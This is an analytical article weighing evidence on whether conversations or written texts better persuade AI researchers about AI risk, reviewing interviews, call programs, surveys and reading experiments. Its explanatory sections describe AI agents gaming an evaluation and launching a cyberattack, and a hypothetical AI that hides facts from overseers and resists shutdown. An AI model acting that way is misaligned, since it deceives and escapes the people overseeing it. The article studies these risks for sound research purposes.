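# One-on-one conversations and written arguments in persuading AI researchers about AI risk

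## The claim that conversation persuades researchers better than text

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, mainly by pursuing goals their designers did not intend. Machine-learning researchers, who build such systems, disagree widely about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

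Some people who think AI risk is serious try to interest researchers in it by sending them something to read or by talking to them one-on-one. Some of these advocates say that conversations persuade researchers when articles don't. Their main example is Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with around 100 AI experts.

Suppose a skeptical researcher is willing to spend only one hour on AI risk, either in conversation or reading. A conversation also takes an hour from someone who knows the subject well, plus time for scheduling, whereas an article takes no extra work when the thousandth person reads it. Conversation therefore has to persuade better than text by a fair margin to justify a program of one-on-one calls, unless the researcher's hour is the only scarce resource, as it may be with a few very influential people.

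### The two arguments for AI risk

Gates put two arguments to the interviewees. The first is that a highly capable system will not optimize exactly what its designers meant it to. Designers cannot give a computer their intention directly, so they choose a measurable stand-in, such as a score, and training adjusts the system until its behavior earns a high score. Where the score and the intention differ, the system can score higher by exploiting the gap than by doing what the designers had in mind, and a more capable system will find more of these gaps. Gaming the score is a nuisance when the system is weak, but on this argument it becomes dangerous when the system is powerful and acts in the world. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) describes a recent case. OpenAI was testing agents (AI programs that carry out digital tasks on their own) on cybersecurity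 problems, some of them impossible. The agents found ways to cheat and tried to trick the automated evaluation system into accepting the results. While working out how to exploit that system, they mounted a massive cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened in July 2026, four years after Gates's interviewees judged the argument, so they did not have this example to consider.

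The second argument is that a highly capable system has an incentive to stop people from shutting it off, whatever its goal. For example, a system meant to keep a warehouse stocked can't do so while it is off. If it can foresee being shut off and can do something about it, some of the plans that keep the shelves fullest will include keeping people away from the switch. The same is true of almost any other goal, and the system doesn't need feelings or a programmed will to live. It has a similar incentive to acquire money, computing power and whatever else helps with nearly any goal. Specialists call this tendency *instrumental convergence*. It applies only to systems that choose actions by their expected results, so a researcher who thinks future AI will remain a tool has no reason to accept the argument. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without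 their own goals or drives, and 35% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly.

### The four premises

As an argument, the case for talking runs as follows:

1. Conversations have changed researchers' minds about AI risk.
2. Written arguments shown to similar researchers have not changed their minds, or have changed them less.
3. Controlled studies on other subjects show that dialogue beats text and that its effect lasts.
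4. The reason is that a conversation answers the listener's own objections.

Therefore, talking is the better use of the hour.

Premise 1 is a causal claim. It is false if the researchers would have changed their views just as much without the conversation, or if they only said their views had changed. Self-reports, such as telling a pleasant interviewer that the talk was thought-provoking, are weaker evidence than a difference between answers given before and after the conversation.

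Premise 2 fails if a text shifts the beliefs of comparable researchers as much as a conversation does. The premise is easy to accept too quickly, because a small study can fail to detect an article's effect, and a dull or dated article is poor evidence of how persuasive the best articles are.

Premise 3 is false if people randomly assigned to receive the same material as dialogue or as text shift by equal amounts. It also makes a separate claim about durability, the share of an immediate effect that remains weeks or months later. Dialogue could persuade people more at first and lose its lead within a month. Some of the relevant evidence comes from deep canvassing, in which canvassers and voters exchange personal stories on the doorstep or by telephone. Findings about voters may not hold for machine-learning researchers, so premise 3 could be true of people in general and still not support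 the claim about researchers.

Premise 4 is false if a conversation that ignores the listener's objections persuades as well as one that answers them.

If there were solid evidence for premises 1 and 2, the conclusion would follow from those two alone. Premise 3, about voters, supports it only by analogy, so it matters more when the direct evidence is weak. Premise 4 offers a reason why the conclusion would be true, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, since conversation might persuade better simply because people feel obliged to sit through it. If conversation persuades better only because it answers objections, a written list of replies would have much of the same effect on any reader whose objection is on the list.

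### What "conversation" bundles together

Comparing a call with an article means comparing at least five things at once, each of which can vary independently.

| Component | In a one-on-one call | With an article | A way to vary it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Either person can ask, object or interrupt | None | Hold a live talk with some people; give others the transcript of a similar one |
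| Content | Depends on what comes up | The same for every reader | Keep the format and change the arguments |
| Messenger | A particular person, often likable, perhaps a fellow researcher | A name at the top of the page | Have different people deliver one script |
| Time and attention | Close to the full hour | Anything from a skim to a careful reading | Pay readers to read for the full hour |
| Who agrees to take part | People willing to talk to a stranger about AI risk | People willing to open a link | Recruit everyone first, then assign the format by chance |

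Conversation may persuade researchers better than text because they give it more time and attention, a difference that is easy to overlook. A researcher who accepts a link may spend four minutes on it, while one who joins a call usually stays to the end. If this explains the advantage of calls, getting researchers to read a good essay carefully and without distraction would work as well.

The last row describes what statisticians call selection, which can distort results badly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. The average among researchers was 16.2% in the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research project that polls authors at leading AI venues. Some of that gap has other causes, since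 the Harvard question was worded slightly differently, offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and was asked more than two years later. Still, people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably not typical of the field. This could bias a study of persuasion in either direction, because volunteers may be more open to the argument than their colleagues, or they may already accept it and have little room left to move.

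### Control groups and measures of effect

A test of persuasion needs a control group, people randomly assigned to receive no persuasion or something unrelated. Suppose 100 researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% on average. An interviewer talks with each of them, and six months later the average is 16%. The talks may have caused the increase, but without a control group we can't tell how much of it would have happened anyway.

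Now suppose that a coin toss had sent only half of the researchers to the interviewer. Those 50 still went from 10% to 16%. The other 50 talked to nobody and went from 10% to 14% over the same six months because of what they saw in the news. The talks then added two points and the news added four. The coin toss makes the two halves alike on average, even in traits nobody thought to measure. If the researchers had chosen for themselves, the curious ones would have taken the call, and the two groups would have differed from the start.

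Similar news did come out in the autumn of 2026. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported on November 5 that AI development at the company Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), alarm rose sharply in those weeks among people who already feared AI takeover, and some industry watchers who had been more skeptical partly changed their position. If an interviewer had happened to call those skeptics in October, their change of position by Christmas would have looked like a result of the call.

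Studies state the size of an effect in two ways. Percentage points are plain differences on a 0–100 scale: a move from 10% to 16% is six percentage points, although it is also a 60% increase, and it is worth checking which of the two a summary means. The other measure, *d*, divides the difference by the standard deviation, a number that describes how widely people's answers spread around their average:

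*d* = (change with the talk − change without it) ÷ standard deviation

If the standard deviation in the example is 20 points, the talks had an effect of (6 − 4) ÷ 20, or *d* = 0.1. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Using *d* lets readers compare a study that uses a 0–100 scale with one that uses a five-point scale, but *d* also depends on how much people disagreed to begin with. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the same two-point shift would be *d* = 0.4.

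### What researchers believed at the last count

How far researchers can be persuaded depends on what they already believe. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, is the latest round of a survey that the project has run since 2016, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the main numbers. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake.

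The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was 18.3%, raised by some very large answers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The median had been 5% in 2023, so it doubled in about a year, although different people answered in the two rounds. Anyone running a conversation program through 2024 without a control group could easily have credited some of that increase to the conversations.

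Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how AI Impacts framed the extinction question in the 2023 round of its survey. Wording does affect other answers in the survey. According to Portfolio, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of full automation of every occupation only by 2098. On extinction, however, the average across the three versions of the question was 18.2%, almost exactly the figure for the general version, so this result does not seem to depend on one phrase.

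Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not respond, which is harder to correct for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts thinks that staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. This may lower the level of concern that the survey measures. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found that the academics were more skeptical of explosive AI progress than the people at frontier labs.

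The news outlet Cybernews ran a more recent but small poll of 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. The question differs too much from that of AI Impacts to infer a trend from the two.

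A researcher can give the risk some probability and still care more about other problems. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but only 46% called powerful AI with badly set goals a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for the spread of false information. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. So the skeptic in the opening question is often someone who would say "perhaps 5 or 10%" and then go on with other work. A conversation could raise that estimate or change what the person does without doing both.

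Field's survey, posted in January 2025, gives one possible reason for the skepticism. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. He asked how well they knew several ideas from the safety literature. Of those who replied, 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea behind the second argument above. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

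Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this literature than from disagreement with it. The data weakly support this. The better people knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation may also run the other way, with worry leading people to read the literature. The sample included about ten safety researchers, whose work makes them both familiar with the terms and worried about the risks, and they alone could produce some of the correlation. People can also hold the idea without knowing the term. 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. Many of the same experts were also unfamiliar with a basic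 concept in machine learning theory, empirical risk minimization, which 43% had at most heard of.

Lack of information is still a plausible cause of skepticism for some researchers. This weakens the case for conversation, because an article can supply missing information as well as a caller can, provided the researcher reads it. Field tried this on a small scale with passages that took less than five minutes to read, and found no clear effect. Any advantage unique to conversation should be largest among researchers who already know the argument and have a reply to it.

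## What interviews and calls with AI researchers found

The main evidence for premise 1 dates from February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT came out. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, talked with 97 AI researchers over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each. Five came through outside recommendations. The other 92 had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in 2021, and according to the project's archive page, *Interviews*, they were selected at random. The 97 were mostly young academics, with a median age of about 30, and 38 were PhD students.

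Gates invited researchers at random, but those who accepted were not a random sample. To limit the bias this could cause, the first email did not mention risks from advanced AI, as Gates (2022) explained in a talk at Stanford that June. Interviewees still had to be willing to talk to a stranger for up to an hour, which probably excluded the busiest and least patient researchers. But they were much more typical of AI researchers than the audience at the Harvard event, and only 41% of them had heard of AI alignment.

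### The script

Gates first asked what area of AI the person worked in, what excited and worried them most about AI, and what the world would look like in 50 years or more. Most had not thought that far ahead. Gates then explained briefly that deep learning took off in 2012, that ten years later a single system, GPT-3, could do some translation, coding and mathematics, and that a lot of money and talent was still going into the field. The next question was whether this would ever lead to AI general enough to do any current job, including a chief executive's or a scientist's, and if so, when.

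Gates then used an imaginary "CEO AI" to present the two arguments. In the alignment argument, people tell the CEO AI to maximize profit without exploiting anyone, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to put such wishes into a mathematical form that a machine can optimize. In the shutdown argument, Gates added the safeguard that humans must approve every big plan after reading a one-page memo. The AI notices that certain facts in the memo lead people to shut it down, so it leaves those facts out and can go on making profit.

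After each story, Gates asked whether the argument seemed right, and often argued back. Gates's last questions were whether the person had heard of AI safety and AI alignment, what would lead them to work on it, and whether they had changed their mind about anything. Gates did not always reach these questions, and some people spent so long on the earlier ones that they never heard the shutdown argument.

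### Objections and replies

Many interviewees thought that engineers would solve the alignment problem in the normal course of developing AI. Some said that people would test systems before releasing them, that designers would choose better goals, or that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. Others argued that humans have alignment problems too, so a badly aligned machine may be no worse than a badly behaved person.

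Gates answered the comparison with humans in some detail. Most people have much less power than a general AI would have. Humans also share a biology and much of their culture, so a machine's values could be far stranger than any person's. And since people are building the machine, they have a chance to get its values right. Gates's answer to the point about normal progress was weaker. It was that progress might not solve the problem, given who is developing these systems and what their goals are. That gives some reason for doubt, but a researcher who has watched engineers fix one fault after another could reasonably remain unconvinced.

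Interviewees most often objected to the shutdown argument by saying that nobody would design the system's goal this way, or that humans or other AIs would oversee it. Some said that people could physically stop the machine, or not tell it that it can be shut down. Gates replied that a system able to reason as well as a person could foresee an attempt to stop it and copy itself onto the internet, could deceive its overseers, and could work out that machines get switched off. Gates was more sympathetic to those who said it is too early to predict how such systems will fail. Someone who worried about alignment in the 1950s, without knowing about deep learning, could hardly have made much progress on it.

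Some interviewees accepted that there was a problem but ranked it below others. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, which Gates thinks may have affected how people felt about such risks.

### Changes of position during the interviews

Of the 97 interviewees, 55 called the alignment argument valid, and 55 called the shutdown argument valid, though they were not the same 55 people. These totals are generous because they count anyone who ever said "valid" as agreeing, whatever else they said. Of those who responded to the alignment argument, 58 called it invalid at some point and 40 never called it valid, so at least 18 people (58 − 40) took both positions in one conversation. The same subtraction gives at least 15 people for the shutdown argument (51 − 36).

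These 18 and 15 people may have changed their minds, or they may have been thinking aloud. The published totals don't show which position came first. The coding is also rough, because one person who knew what the study was about did most of it, with only occasional corrections from Gates.

Thirty people said at some point that general AI will never arrive, and nine of them also gave a date range in the same conversation. Gates's team checked the order for four of the nine, and the "never" seems to have come first. This is better evidence of a changed mind than a person's later recollection, because the transcript contains both positions. The change was modest, though. Four of the nine moved to "more than 200 years", which is unlikely to change anybody's research plans, and only two moved to less than 50.

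One of the public transcripts, *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* (2022), shows how a person can agree with the arguments without changing their mind. The interviewee, a computational neuroscientist who had never heard of AI alignment, "completely" agreed with the alignment argument, but for a different reason from Gates's. The neuroscientist thought society could never settle on what goal to give such a system. Gates answered that even one person's wishes would be hard to convey. The neuroscientist agreed and added that nobody understands how current systems work.

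In response to the shutdown argument, the neuroscientist said that giving a CEO AI the goal of maximizing profit seemed ridiculous, but granted that simple goals can have terrible consequences in large, complex systems. Gates then asked what it would take for the neuroscientist to work on the problem. The neuroscientist wanted evidence that the field was heading toward an existential risk in the next few years. Gates replied that the danger would probably not come that soon and mentioned an estimate of 2060, so the neuroscientist still had a reason to wait. When Gates asked at the end about any change of mind, the neuroscientist said, "I don't think I've particularly changed my mind about anything," but had enjoyed the conversation.

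The neuroscientist agreed with the arguments but probably held most of these views before the call, and they didn't lead to any plan to act. The call would still count as a success if success were measured by agreement, so the number of interviewees who agreed is weak evidence of how many the interview persuaded.

### What the interviewees reported afterwards

Gates asked some interviewees at the end of the call whether they had changed their minds. On 29 July, five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees two yes/no questions about the interview's effects, and 82 replied. Gates did not send the questions to the other 11, who had already agreed to share their transcripts.

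| Question | Answers | Yes | Share of answers | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have you changed your mind on anything during this interview? | 58 | 24 | 41% | 25% |
| Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs? | 82 | 42 | 51% | 43% |
| Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work? | 82 | 12 | 15% | 12% |

The last column counts everyone without an answer as a "no". For the question about changing one's mind, that column's figure is probably more accurate than 41%, because Gates usually skipped the question when a person showed little sign of having changed their mind, especially if the conversation had annoyed them. Gates began asking it outright only in later interviews. Of the 58 who answered, 22 said no and 12 gave an ambiguous answer.

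Missing answers matter much less for the two email questions, since 95% of the people Gates emailed replied. The email also asked for permission to publish the person's transcript, which gave people a practical reason to answer and may have raised the reply rate.

The bigger problem is that a "yes" is hard to interpret. Gates did not measure anyone's beliefs before the interview and had no control group. To say that the interview had a lasting effect, participants had to guess what they would have believed without it, and people are not good at this, especially after five months of AI news.

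A yes to the question about lasting effects also doesn't show which way a researcher's beliefs moved. A researcher could truthfully answer yes after becoming more certain that AI risk is nonsense, or after starting to think sometimes about general AI for the first time while remaining unworried.

Interviewees who accepted the alignment argument reported lasting effects less often than the other respondents. One might expect the opposite if the interviews worked mainly by convincing people of the arguments. Of the 47 people who had called the argument valid and answered the email, 21 (45%) reported a lasting effect, compared with 21 (60%) of the other 35. The difference of 15 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. For the shutdown argument the difference runs in the opposite direction, with 54% of the 46 who called it valid reporting a lasting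 effect, compared with about 47% of the other 36.

One possible explanation for this is that some of those who called the alignment argument valid already believed it and so could not be persuaded of it, while some who rejected it may have moved from contempt to mild doubt. Another is that "lasting effect" mostly meant "I found it interesting", and the figures aren't enough to tell which is right. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, concedes that the lasting effect on people's beliefs is hard to know, but adds that comments from some of them suggest it was meaningful to many.

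Gates puts more weight on the link between the two kinds of self-report. People who said during the interview that they had changed their mind were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions). Gates concludes that asking people at the end of a call whether they changed their mind is a useful test of whether the call worked. The correlation suggests that people weren't answering at random, but each person gave both answers to the same friendly interviewer, and someone who said yes out of politeness the first time is likely to do so again. Also, 7 of the 19 people who said in the interview that they had not changed their mind later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, so the two questions can't be measuring quite the same thing.

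The answers given during the interview are better evidence that conversations have changed some researchers' minds than the follow-up is, because news events and colleagues cannot explain a change that happens within 50 minutes of talking. Politeness can explain some of the 24 yes answers, but probably not all of them. The interviews therefore support premise 1 if it means that conversation sometimes changes a researcher's mind about something. They do not show how often this happens, how far people move, or whether the change concerns AI risk in particular, since the question was about changing one's mind "on anything".

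### Interest in the problem and new actions at work

Only 12 people reported taking new actions at work, but it is harder to say yes to this question just to be polite, because that means claiming to have done something. None of the 19 people who had said the interview didn't change their mind reported a new action, which is consistent with that answer.

Gates asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment research. Of the 55 who responded, 13 were potentially interested, though almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Eleven of the 13 answered a follow-up email five months later, and none reported a new action. Yet 7 of the 28 people who had said no to alignment work and answered the email did report one. At the same 25% rate, two or three of the 11 interested people should have reported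 an action, and the chance of none doing so is about 4%. That is low, but comparing this many subgroups will produce a few results this unlikely by chance.

A researcher who says "I might be interested" at the end of a pleasant call has given little sign that they will act. Gates suggests that people took the question to be about their circumstances, such as whether they were free to take on a project close to their current research. Gates recommends offering researchers concrete technical problems related to their own work. This may well be good advice, but it doesn't explain why the people who had turned down alignment work were the ones who acted.

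Almost all of the 12 who took new actions had never heard of AI alignment before the interviews. So the clearest reported effects were among people who were new to the subject, as one would expect if Field's suggestion about unfamiliarity is right. They might have learned the same things from an article.

### Who is likely to be moved

After spending more than 40 hours comparing the interviewees' traits with their answers, Gates concluded that a program mostly cannot save time by identifying researchers who are open to persuasion and calling only them. Neither a person's view of when general AI will arrive nor their initial sympathy for the arguments predicted a lasting effect or a new action. Age did not matter either, nor did whether the person worked in a university or a company. Those who thought general AI would never arrive were somewhat less likely to say they had changed their minds,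 but this result is weak.

Gates found that researchers who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure of how much someone publishes and how often they are cited, and tended to be at better-ranked universities. The correlation with university rank was 0.37 in size, with no correction for the large number of comparisons. Believing that general AI will ever arrive was nearly a prerequisite for concern. A persuasion program needs to know which researchers are likely to change their minds, which these findings don't show.

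Finding no pattern could mean that conversation works about equally well on all sorts of researchers, which would support premise 1, or that the yes/no answers were mostly noise. With 82 answers and a vague question, I would expect to detect only a very strong pattern, so the result shouldn't discourage anyone from looking again with better measures.

### Arkose's calls

Gates later founded a nonprofit, Arkose, which held one-on-one calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of participants had only one call. The caller introduced catastrophic risks from AI, discussed research directions close to the participant's field, and suggested jobs, funding or training. Afterwards Arkose could introduce the participant to one of 41 expert advisors, and 114 participants set goals for Arkose to check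 on later.

In the 2022 interviews, Gates asked both skeptics and believers what they thought of two arguments, whereas the Arkose calls were mostly about how to get involved. Arkose addressed its public invitation to people "interested in starting AI safety research", so someone who dismisses AI risk has little reason to book a call.

The email campaign also selected for interest. Arkose wrote to between 200 and 500 professionals a week, and 2.3% responded. Of the 311 calls, 179 came from emails to authors at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, whom Arkose had first filtered for those most likely to benefit. At a 2.3% response rate, 179 calls take at least about 7,800 emails. The response rate also fell from 2.9% to 1.7% during the program. Arkose attributed this partly to having already contacted its most promising leads, and partly to a new caller in Britain whose working hours suited Americans less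 well. We can't learn much from the calls about the roughly 98% of people who didn't accept one.

According to Arkose, 78% of the participants who gave feedback said that the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so the share among all participants could be anywhere from about 41% (0.52 × 0.78), if none of the others would have said the same, to about 89%, if all of them would have. It is probably in the lower half of that range, since people who got nothing out of a call have less reason to fill in a feedback form.

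Even 41% would be impressive if "accelerated" meant that a skeptic had come to take AI risk seriously. It usually meant something smaller. Arkose published a breakdown in 2024, when 86 people had answered:

| Expected effect of the call | Share of the 86 |
|---|---|
| Acceleration of up to 3 months | 61.6% |
| Acceleration of 3 to 12 months | 13.9% |
| Significant change of trajectory | 3.5% |

The last row represents three people. Nearly four-fifths of those who reported an acceleration put it at three months or less, and all of them were predicting their own behavior right after a friendly call. Saying that a call sped up someone's involvement by two months assumes that they would have become involved anyway. Such a speedup can be valuable, and Arkose considered one to three months a great outcome for a professor. But it helps people who are already interested, while premise 1 is about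 changing minds. A call that raised a skeptic's estimate of the risk from 2% to 8% would count as a failure on this measure if he then went back to his own research.

Arkose sent a later form six months after the call, asking what people had done since. When Arkose had held 223 calls, 12 people had returned this form. Five of them had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These actions are stronger evidence than a predicted acceleration, but twelve replies are too few to estimate a rate, and people who had acted may have been more likely to reply.

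Arkose's calls provide some evidence on whether the effect depends on Gates, a question that Gates's interviews leave open. Gates held most of the early calls, and Victoria Brook, who took over as executive director, held the later ones. Of those who gave feedback after a call, 79% of the people who spoke with Gates reported an acceleration, compared with 76% of the 38 who spoke with Brook. The ratings therefore did not depend much on which of the two made the call, although both were committed to the cause and Gates had reviewed some of Brook's calls.

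Arkose estimated that another year at its existing size would cost $300,000, or around $1,000 per call. Its past calls may have cost more. It received $683,000 from one funder in mid-2023 and expected the money to last until May or June 2025. If it spent all of this, the 311 calls cost about $2,200 each, including the website and setting up the organization. At $1,000 per call, and if 41% of calls led to a reported acceleration (the lower bound), each acceleration cost about $2,400.

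Arkose closed in 2025 because it could not raise more money. It had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work, and several had told it that it nearly met their bar. Most gave little or no explanation. Arkose guessed that funders might worry about a clumsy call putting a senior researcher off the subject for good. It acknowledged on its funding page that some participants had found their calls actively unhelpful, though it thought these cases were rare. The closure is weak evidence about whether the calls persuaded anyone, since funders also compare a program with everything else they could fund. One commenter on the closing announcement did not think any other organization was doing the same work.

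### Hobbhahn's conversations with academics

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) is Marius Hobbhahn's informal account, not a formal study, of several years of talking to between 100 and 200 academics, most of them PhD students. Hobbhahn was then a PhD student in Tübingen, Germany. He counts short chats, group meetings, invited talks and two poster sessions among his conversations, so this is not purely evidence about one-on-one calls.

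Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected. He found that technical problems interested them more than extinction, and that opening with extinction made them take him less seriously. He did better when he began with the fact that nobody can see inside a neural network well enough to know what it is doing, then asked what could go wrong if much more powerful systems had the same flaw. Extinction often came up after half an hour of discussion. He also had more success when he suggested a problem close to the person's research and when he sent academic papers instead of blog posts.

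His main advice is to explain rather than try to convince. When he set out to convert people, most conversations felt like failures and he became less willing to take criticism seriously. When he explained why some people worry about AI, listeners could draw their own conclusions, and he thinks they responded better.

Hobbhahn acknowledges that these are his impressions. He did not systematically record what people believed before and after the conversations, or try the two approaches on comparable groups. He says his conversations became much more fruitful over about three years, but he can't tell whether he had improved his pitch, gained credibility by becoming a PhD student, or lowered his standards. AI systems also became more capable over that time, which made the danger easier to imagine. Any of these could make a change of approach look more effective than it was.

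Hobbhahn's experience seems to conflict with Gates's data on seniority. He found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, while in Gates's interviews the researchers who accepted the arguments had higher h-indices. Hobbhahn had talked to only a handful of professors and warns against relying on this observation. Professors may also be more dismissive of a doctoral student like Hobbhahn than of a Stanford postdoc like Gates, which would explain the difference.

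Hobbhahn knows of people who changed their minds about AI safety because of these conversations, and of some who went into the field. Similarly, 24 interviewees told Gates that they had changed their minds. But Hobbhahn also reports that people who accept that the problem is serious, and who know they could contribute, rarely change what they do. Many preferred to make their existing research sound more like safety work. In a later comment, mostly about lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, he estimated that probably fewer than one in ten meaningfully change their actions.

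## What written arguments have been shown to do

Premise 2 is that written arguments have not changed researchers' beliefs, or have changed them less than conversations have. Researchers read such arguments in two studies. In one they rated the texts, and in the other they reported their beliefs before and after reading.

### How researchers rated introductory texts

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked roughly 28 randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences to work through eight introductions to AI safety. Some were essays and some were recorded talks with transcripts. The suggested times total three and a half hours, about four times as long as one of Gates's interviews. Participants rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

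*More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, came first on all three questions. It averaged 5.7 for liking, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 means "I loved it". Gates's own talk about the interviews came second for liking, at 5.4. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI was the least liked and the least informative, and for agreement it shared last place with an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard. The exact order near the top means little, since one commenter on the post calculated that a gap as large as the one between the top two liking scores would occur by chance about 29% of the time if researchers liked both equally.

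Overall, the researchers preferred technical pieces written by and for machine-learning researchers. They complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk or fear, and asked for empirical evidence. Carlsmith's and Cotra's pieces are popular among effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI risk. The essay that convinced an advocate may therefore be the wrong one to send a researcher, and the researcher's indifference to it is little evidence of how a better text would do. Hobbhahn's advice to send papers instead of blog posts doesn't quite fit these results, since the favorite was a series of blog posts. The author and the intended reader may matter more than the format.

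It is unclear why the researchers preferred some pieces to others. Another commenter pointed out that some of the better-liked pieces argue less forcefully for existential risk, and that Cotra's and Carlsmith's may be the most direct. If researchers disliked the conclusion, rewriting those two pieces in a more technical style would not help much. Gates's talk is a partial counterexample, because it covers the arguments for AI risk at length and still did well. The researchers also saw who wrote each piece, so Steinhardt's standing in the field may have raised his scores. They all went through the material in the same order, with Carlsmith's piece right after Steinhardt's.

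The bigger limitation is that Gates and Burns measured how researchers rated the texts, not whether the texts changed their beliefs. A researcher can love an essay that repeats what he already thinks, or dislike one and still worry about it for weeks. Even if they had measured beliefs before and after, they could not have attributed a change to any one text, because everybody read all of them and there was no control group. Their pilot can help an advocate choose which text to send, but it isn't evidence that sending it will change a researcher's mind.

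### A randomized test on researchers

Field's survey of AI experts did include a randomized test. Survey software gave each participant one of four passages by chance, each taking less than five minutes to read:

- an excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, which was also among the texts in the pilot
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolates recent progress into a vivid scenario of the near future
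- an excerpt from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, a well-known warning about technology that focuses on fields other than AI
- a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither general AI nor extinction and served as the control

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their concern rose slightly, but Field could not show that the passages had a significant effect. Even Aschenbrenner's scenario and the WIRED article got similar responses. Participants rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four, but it had no clear effect on their beliefs. This is a good reason not to treat high ratings as evidence of persuasion.

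Field interprets the small shifts as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews and may get defensive when challenged. That could be true, but the test was too small to support it. Of the 111 participants, 87 continued past the reading. If they were split evenly, each passage had about 22 readers, and one of the three "risk" passages was mostly about something else. The 24 dropouts could also have distorted the comparison if some quit because of the passage they got.

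One participant objected that Aschenbrenner reasoned like the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who, as this participant saw it, expected human-level intelligence once a chip had as many transistors as a brain has neurons. Another complained that the reading offered drama instead of evidence. A caller would have heard these objections and could have tried to answer them. Because the passages were very short and Field did not check beliefs again later, the test doesn't show how an hour of careful reading would affect beliefs or whether any change would last.

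The only evidence for Premise 2 is therefore one inconclusive test. The premise may still be true, but nobody has shown that reading a good text carefully fails to change researchers' minds.

### Tests on the public

Much larger experiments have found that written warnings about AI can shift the public's beliefs, at least for a few minutes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see five headlines with short lead texts about existential risk, five about AI's present harms, five about its benefits, or no headlines.

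The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm. Compared with the group that saw no headlines, ratings were 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third, about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so someone could give a higher rating without thinking a catastrophe more probable. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up.

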